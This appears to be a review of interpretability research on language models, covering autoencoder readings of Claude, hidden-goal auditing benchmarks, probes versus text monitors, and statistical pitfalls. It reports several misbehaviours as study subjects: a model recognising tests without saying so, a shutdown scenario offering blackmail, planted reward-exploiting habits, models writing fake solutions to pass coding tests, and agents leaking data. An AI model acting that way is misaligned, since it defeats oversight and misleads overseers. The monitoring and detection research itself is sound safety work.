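Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, to investigate odd behaviour that ran through whole conversations. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same early signs in four other languages and suspected faulty training data. They later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. This is good evidence for the method because the descriptions led the team to a prediction they could check outside the model.

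In another case, the team rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on it instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that the earlier answer had a stronger influence than the tool's result.

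The main finding was that Claude often seemed to recognise a test without saying so in writing. The team had a grader check the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of its responses, and one sign of this recognition was enough to flag the whole transcript. Anthropic reports that this flagged 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten Claude never wrote that it might be in a test.

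Flagging a transcript when any one of its 50 descriptions shows a sign makes the result sensitive to small error rates. If each description independently had a 1% chance of giving a false sign, 39% of transcripts would be wrongly flagged. Few transcripts from real use were flagged, which suggests that the actual error rate is far smaller. The method also missed cases. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Claude wrote about its suspicions more often than the descriptions mentioned them, partly because the method sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long.

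Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the team made changes that should strengthen or weaken that belief. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the model's measured awareness of being tested or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within the noise. Adding a vector for "this is a test" raised it on all six evaluations where the team tried this, and subtracting the vector lowered it.

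These results are encouraging, but a verbalizer could produce them without reading a belief. Realistic prompts contain fewer clues, so a verbalizer that guessed from the text would also report tests less often. When the team adds a vector about testing, the verbalizer may just describe that vector. It would be better to check whether the readings predict how Claude behaves on new prompts, after accounting for what a reader could have guessed from the text.

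In a small experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Claude almost always gave an even one. The team edited the autoencoder's description to mention a penalty instead of a reward, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference at one token. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when the team added a random vector. However, the setup was brittle, and the behaviour did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public interface.

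### Scores on auditing benchmarks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents look for the hidden goal that Marks and others had planted for their auditing experiment. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had learned habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, that exploited supposed flaws in the systems that score models during training. The agents had to find the common motive behind these habits. Without access to the training data, agents with an autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

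The advantage disappeared when the agents could search the model's pretraining documents, which described the flaws. The autoencoder also didn't help them find significantly more of the individual habits. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already seen to the motive. The choice of layer mattered too, since the output of an autoencoder for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but not the motive.

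In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw-text continuations, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
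| Many simulated user messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. They made results slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing.

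Honesty steering did harm because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Any study that treats a steered answer as a confession risks the same mistake. For a model that wrote fake solutions to pass coding tests, sparse autoencoders showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent didn't work out what these meant. An accurate reading isn't enough if the investigator can't turn it into the right hypothesis. A more capable agent might avoid some of these problems with the same tools.

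### Mapping capabilities onto groups of features

Unlike a hidden motive, which is one behaviour, a capability such as factual recall covers thousands of questions. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to find groups of features that correspond to capabilities. They grouped sparse-autoencoder features from small open models that responded similarly across tasks. They settled on 270 groups, which they call parcels after the divisions in maps of the brain, and linked each capability to a weighted set of parcels.

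Suppressing the parcels linked to a capability lowered the log-probability of the right answer more than suppressing unrelated ones did. This supports the map, but Sun and colleagues chose the links partly by activation and intervention effects, so similar effects are convincing only on examples not used to choose the links. Descriptions of the parcels predicted their activity on held-out datasets better than simpler baselines did, which is stronger evidence.

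The map also shows why we can't link a parcel to just one kind of success or failure. A parcel for identifying countries was more active in false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, but more active in true answers to plain factual questions. Retrieving facts seems to help with ordinary questions, while misleading ones also require the model to check what it retrieves.

Sun and colleagues then used the map to detect false answers. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The map averaged 0.681 on a model with 2 billion parameters and 0.840 on one with 9 billion, higher than the uncertainty measures, consistency checks and probes they compared it with. It reached about 0.99 at detecting when a model had failed to refuse a harmful request.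 The refusal result is less impressive because anyone can usually tell from a reply whether the model refused. The competing methods used perplexity, logits and perturbations, which are much easier to beat than a classifier that reads the reply.

Changing parcel activity raised the smaller model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the change also needs to be tested on harmless requests. For now, the map is a promising summary of which features tend to work together, but it doesn't explain how any capability works.

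### Beating a reader of the text

A claim that a representation explains a behaviour should lead to correct predictions on new inputs. Researchers should fix the direction, layer and threshold first, then test on new topics as well as new prompts. The predictions should also be better than those of a language model that reads the same text without seeing the activations. Otherwise, the interpretation of the activations may be correct but adds nothing to what the text already shows.

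*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) has a good design for such a comparison. It tests whether a probe can predict that an AI agent is about to leak information, and scores the probe and a text monitor on the same calls to the model. It compares each call only with others from the same scenario and round, so a detector that had only learned which scenarios tend to go wrong would score 0.5. The text monitor reads either the full input or the latest message, and the paper reports whichever works better.

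Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* In one task, a user gave a model a hint, and the model then judged whether someone in a story was in the wrong. A monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. Some monitors read the model's activations from the original run, while others read its activations on an altered version of the text, such as a paraphrase or the same text with an extra system prompt.

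Monitors given the original activations reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models, at most 0.014 above the best alternative. Most of the information needed for monitoring was therefore also available when the same model reread the exchange. The gap was larger on examples where paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour, which is where the original computation should matter most. The models gave single-token answers and wrote no reasoning, so the result may not hold for long answers.

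Other results favour activations. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used them to predict which AI agents would fail and stop those agents early. In one setting, a probe saved 41.6%, compared with 9.9% for a monitor based on simple features of the agent's behaviour. Adding those features to the probe brought no gain. But simple features are a weak baseline, and a capable language model reading the transcript might have done better.

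A probe can be worth using even if it performs no better than a text monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that probes reuse activations the model has already computed, so they don't need another language model to process the text.

### Rare behaviour and false alarms

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 conversations contain deception, and a probe detects 95% of deceptive conversations with false alarms on 5% of the rest. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are really deceptive, is

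95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%.

The next table gives the precision for other cases, always with 95% detection.

| Share of conversations with the behaviour | Precision at 5% false alarms | Precision at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 9% |

Many test sets contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as in the top row. A probe that scores very well on such a set may be useless as an alarm in ordinary use. AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. Researchers should report the false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations, at the threshold they plan to use. To measure a rate near 0.1%, they need thousands of conversations, since 1,000 would produce only about one false alarm.

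A second check can raise precision. Suppose a text monitor examines the 590 flagged conversations, confirms 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the others. That leaves about 86 correct flags and 10 false ones, for a precision of about 90%. This calculation assumes that the text monitor is no more likely to err on conversations the probe misclassified. If the probe mostly picks up information that is already in the text, the two will tend to make the same mistakes, and the precision will be lower.

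## Covering a whole model and making the results comparable

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so a 1,000-token document produces 80,000 residual-stream activations. A verbalizer that wrote 500 tokens about each activation would produce 40 million tokens. Researchers can read only a sample of this. Barez and colleagues complain that published work often relies on carefully selected examples and may leave out failures and coverage statistics. Readers can't tell from selected examples how often a method works or how much of the model nobody has examined.

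### Drawing a sample

Suppose a researcher draws 400 of the 80,000 activations from one document at random and can explain what 240 of them contribute to the output. The share explained is about 60%, give or take 5 points, but only for that document. Neighbouring positions hold similar information, so it is better to draw four activations from each of 100 documents than 400 from one. The researcher should also sample each layer and each kind of token separately, or rare kinds will hardly appear. Even then, explaining 60% of the activations may not mean explaining 60% of the computation, since the 160 unexplained ones might have most of the effect on the output.

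*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples features well. It takes the 100 features whose removal does the most damage, plus 100 random ones to show how well the method works on a typical feature. The examples used to write descriptions come from one set of articles, and the tests come from another. The examples are drawn from every quarter of a feature's activation range as well as from the top. Some tests use text on which a similar feature fires, which is a harder comparison than random text.

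The sample also has to be large enough. *SAGE* (2025), which uses AI agents to explain sparse-autoencoder features, drew ten features at random from each layer it tested. Even if all ten explanations in a layer were right, the true success rate for that layer could be as low as 69%.

### Results that appear by chance

Testing 100 concepts at 32 layers takes 3,200 tests. If no effect existed, about 160 of them would still pass a 5% significance threshold. These false positives would tend to cluster, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. A concept that passed by chance at layer 14 would probably pass at layers 13 and 15 too, and a reader could mistake the cluster for a real effect in a band of middle layers.

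The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 3,200 ≈ 0.000016 here. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank k at which

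p ≤ k × 0.05 / 3,200.

If the 400th p-value is the last to meet this condition, its limit is 0.00625. All 400 results then pass, and at most about 20 of them should be false.

Either correction works only if researchers count all their tests, including the ones they abandoned. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) is about models of cells, but its record-keeping would suit any field. It lists 153 tests and corrects together all 95 that produced p-values for a hypothesis.

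Choosing concepts and layers in advance is often better than correcting for multiple comparisons afterwards. A researcher who explores freely on one set of prompts, then tests ten concepts at one layer on another set, should expect an average of only 0.5 false positives at a 5% significance threshold.

### What a random network would score

No correction helps if the researcher compares the result with the wrong baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a version of BERT with random weights. Some directions in its activations correlated with the sentiment of film reviews, and a probe for sentiment did better than chance.

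Correcting for multiple tests should remove the correlations but not the probe's success. Random layers still pass on information about the words, so a review containing "terrible" looks different from one containing "superb" in any network. The remedy is to train the same probe on many random networks and compute

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + random networks).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not significantly beat probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat those on random networks only in the middle layers. Any claim that a layer "computes" a property needs this comparison, because a probe may be able to predict the property from the words alone.

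A Bonferroni correction for 3,200 tests would require about 64,000 random networks, so a hundred are too few. Researchers can instead record each random network's highest score across all the tests. A result from the trained model that beats all 100 of these highest scores is hard to attribute to luck.

### When analysts choose different settings

Two careful researchers may still fix different settings in advance. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this matters for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Mahale took seven choices, such as how to switch off a component and how to score the result, and combined options that other researchers had published. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then assigned each circuit mainly to early, middle or late layers. The shares were 47.9%, 8.5% and 43.6%, so two analyses drawn at random disagree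 with a probability of

1 − (0.479² + 0.085² + 0.436²) ≈ 0.57.

When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the figure was still 27%.

These figures probably exaggerate disagreement between experts, because they give every surviving combination equal weight, including ones an expert would avoid. Circuits of the same size also agreed more often than random ones did. But this is one of the most studied circuits, and researchers could still get either "early" or "late" as the result by changing settings that nobody would question. A claim that some behaviour depends on the middle layers should therefore hold under several settings.

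Researchers also need a place to report results that don't hold up. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for a shared platform for negative results, replications and critiques. It cites two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

### The five dimensions of Barez and colleagues

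In November 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed judging interpretability methods on attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Many of their measures use the effect of an intervention, which is the model's score on a behaviour before the intervention minus its score afterwards.

Attribution faithfulness is how well a method's importance scores match these effects. Suppose a method gives a component scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on three prompts, and the measured effects are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The correlation is perfect, but the average absolute error is about 0.07 because the method exaggerates the differences between prompts.

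Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for, so it also gives an estimate of what remains unexplained. For methods that rebuild activations, one measure is

loss recovery = (rebuilt − removed) / (original − removed),

where each term is the model's loss with the activations in that condition. If the original loss is 2.0, the rebuilt activations give 2.2 and removing the activations gives 6.0, the recovery is 3.8/4 = 95%. If removing them gave 10.0 instead, the recovery would be 97.5%, although the rebuilt activations would be no better. It is therefore wise to report the losses as well as the percentage. For a circuit, a simpler measure is the share of prompts on which intervening has more than some minimum effect.

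A finding is stable if it survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed, slightly different settings or a paraphrased prompt. The million-feature transcoder that kept only 2% of its features under a new seed would do very badly here. For paraphrases, the score is 1 minus the ratio of the effects' variance to their mean square. Effects of 3 and 1 on two paraphrases give 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, while effects of 2 and −2 give 0.

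Causal validity covers necessity, sufficiency and specificity. The indirect-object circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when everything outside it was replaced with its average, so its sufficiency is 0.87. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, so their necessity is 0.05. They normally write the answer, but their score is low because spare heads took over. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. An effect of 4 on the target and 0.5 on each of three controls gives 4/5.5 = 0.73. With ten such controls it would be 0.44, so specificity scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same controls.

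Human interpretability refers to whether an explanation helps people. If volunteers predict a model's behaviour correctly 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% with it, the explanation's utility is 15 percentage points. Such studies are expensive, and an explanation that interpretability researchers find clear may make no sense to other experts.

The team also recommends comparing every method with baselines such as random directions, principal components and single neurons, and reporting all five dimensions, not just the favourable ones. They admit that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that testing everything may be impractical in large studies. Researchers who use the five dimensions also need to correct for multiple tests, because anyone who tries enough components will find one that scores well by chance.

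### From good scores to a mechanism

Several explanations can score equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which parts A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A always gives the right output, and so does one containing only B. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the real output 1, which the circuit with only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so it takes both interventions to show that both parts belong in the circuit.

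*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has no general rules for deciding what such results establish. Some of its principles are familiar by now: findings depend on how researchers measure them, the choice of unit is a hypothesis, and a model may contain information it doesn't use. The other three go further.

Researchers can show that a part matters without knowing what it does. When researchers briefly silenced a song region in the brains of zebra finches, the birds' singing broke down at once, but permanent damage to the same region disrupted it only temporarily. The sudden silencing had also disturbed regions downstream. Researchers who remove an attention head should therefore state what they think it does, then predict which quantities later in the model will change and which won't.

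Knowing what each part does doesn't reveal how the parts depend on each other. Researchers silenced a motor area in mice that were preparing a movement. Activity in the area recovered when they silenced it in one hemisphere, but when they silenced it in both, activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each hemisphere can apparently restore activity in the other. Showing this required comparing the two cases, and the same design would suit studies of backup heads in language models.

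The last principle is to look for what stays the same across seeds, tasks and model sizes, and then reconsider whether the original unit of analysis was the right one. If individual features change with every seed but the subspace they span doesn't, the subspace is probably the better unit.

Hu and colleagues don't say how much evidence each step needs, so their principles can't replace measures like those of Barez and colleagues. The principles are more useful for spotting gaps in an argument, such as when researchers remove a head, see the answer change and conclude that the head "retrieves" the answer.

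### Records that others can reuse

Researchers also need to be able to find each other's results before they can compare them, and most results sit in the notebooks of whoever ran the experiment. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a standard record for each component of a network. Its six fields are the component's identity, the concepts it responds to, its relations to other components, its statistics, advice on how to intervene on it and, for attention heads, measures of what it attends to. A program fills in the fields, and users search the records in ordinary language.

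For two small image models, 90% and 97% of the top five results were relevant, compared with 18% and 20% for a standard search of the same statistics. In the image classifier, amplifying the filters found this way switched the prediction to the intended class in 76% of trials, compared with 7% for random filters.

The results for GPT-2 small were more mixed. The search returned 30 of the model's 144 attention heads, and the team reports that these included 5 of the 7 target heads from the indirect-object circuit. A random choice of 30 would find about 1.5 on average. But recall averaged only 41% over eight wordings of the query, and it fell to 20% when the search used all six fields instead of just concepts and relations. The team also had to replace a list of grammatical concepts with functions that earlier circuit studies had identified, so the search may work mainly for things researchers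 already know how to name. After a Bonferroni correction, no field was significantly better at picking out heads with a causal effect on the answer. Chouman and colleagues had registered their predictions before running these experiments and reported the failure.

The format is a sensible start for small models, but nobody has shown that it works on large ones. A record of a middle-layer finding should also include the exact model version, the prompts and token positions, the number of tests, and any failed replications.

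### Comparing one model with another

Matching components by their location won't work across models. Even two training runs of the same model can use different numbers of heads for the same task, as He and colleagues found. Researchers have to compare what the components do together instead.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, introduced a test, called congruity, that doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm. For each of two models, they make altered versions by changing components that don't contribute to the task. An altered version should still use the same algorithm as its original. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own altered version or to those of the other model. If both models use the same algorithm, each answer should come up about half the time. If s is the share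 of comparisons in which the model's own version is closer, then

congruity = 1 − |2s − 1|.

A share of 50% gives 1, a share of 90% gives 0.2 and a share of 100% gives 0.

The test was calibrated on 600 small networks that detect whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The networks used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also seems to measure how similar two algorithms are.

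On the indirect-object task, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier manual work likewise found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. If the result holds more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one in the same family.

There are two reasons for caution. Someone must already have found the circuit, because researchers need to know which components don't matter before altering them. Models in one family also share training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

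Sun and Toneva didn't compare training checkpoints, but the same test could show whether a model changes its algorithm during training. Checkpoints are also useful as controls, because a mechanism that is present before the model can do the task can't fully explain how the model does it. To compare models with different seeds or sizes, researchers should run the same prompts through every model, start from the same relative depth, and report the models in which the finding fails.

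### Automated descriptions

AI models can now write descriptions far faster than people can, but checking them is still hard. An automated system has described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and its descriptions scored slightly better than people's on its developers' own measure (0.61 against 0.55).

In the usual procedure, described in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one language model reads text that activates a feature and writes a description, and a scorer tests the description by making predictions from it. In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires at each token. In detection, it predicts only whether the feature fires in a passage. A detection system built on open models costs about 150 times less than the original simulation method, which used GPT-4, but it is an easier test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns of structural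 shortcuts in the data for such tests. A simple check is to shuffle the descriptions between features, which should bring the score down to chance.

Newer systems revise their descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent write 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 matched prompts that shouldn't, score each description on seven measures, and revise it based on the failures. One feature's first label was about "knowledge and understanding expressions" in technology. The revised label mentioned informal French, which the feature mainly responded to. When several descriptions did about equally well, the agent reported all of them.

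A revised description ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model that wrote it. These percentages are high partly because each original competed with up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. A fairer test would pick the best revision first, then compare it with the original on new prompts.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder job of explaining what each component does in six published circuits. The agents designed their own experiments, and their explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones. But a model that ran no experiments and saw only a fixed set of results did about as well. The model behind the agents, Claude Opus 4.1, also seemed to have memorised the published answer for at least one task.

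The published answers can be wrong too. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia 160M a "previous-token head", but it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 samples of ordinary text. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose testing whether components said to have the same function can replace one another, which requires no expert answers. An agent can't pass this test by remembering a paper, though the test doesn't solve every problem they found.

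### A protocol for reviewers

A reviewer could apply the following checks to a paper about middle layers. If the paper doesn't address one of them, that is usually a reason to narrow its claim rather than to reject the paper.

1. Write down the claim's scope: which model, layers, token positions and kinds of prompt. Check that the authors chose these before seeing the results, or on separate data.
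2. Find out how the authors drew their examples. Ask for a random sample next to the best cases.
3. Count the tests, including abandoned ones. If the authors ran 3,200 and report 200 positive results at a 5% threshold, chance alone could explain about 160.
4. Look for the same analysis on a random network or with shuffled labels, and for a simpler method that might do as well.
5. Check that an intervention supports any claim that the model uses the representation, and that the authors measured its effect on unrelated behaviour.
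6. Ask whether the finding survives another seed, paraphrased prompts and at least one other reasonable setting. If the authors claim that it is general, ask for a second model family.
7. Find the share of the behaviour that remains unexplained, and read some of the failures.
8. If a language model wrote the explanations, check that a different model tested them on new text, including text chosen to be confusing.
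9. Check that the authors have released the prompts, code and individual results, so that someone else could repeat the analysis with different settings.
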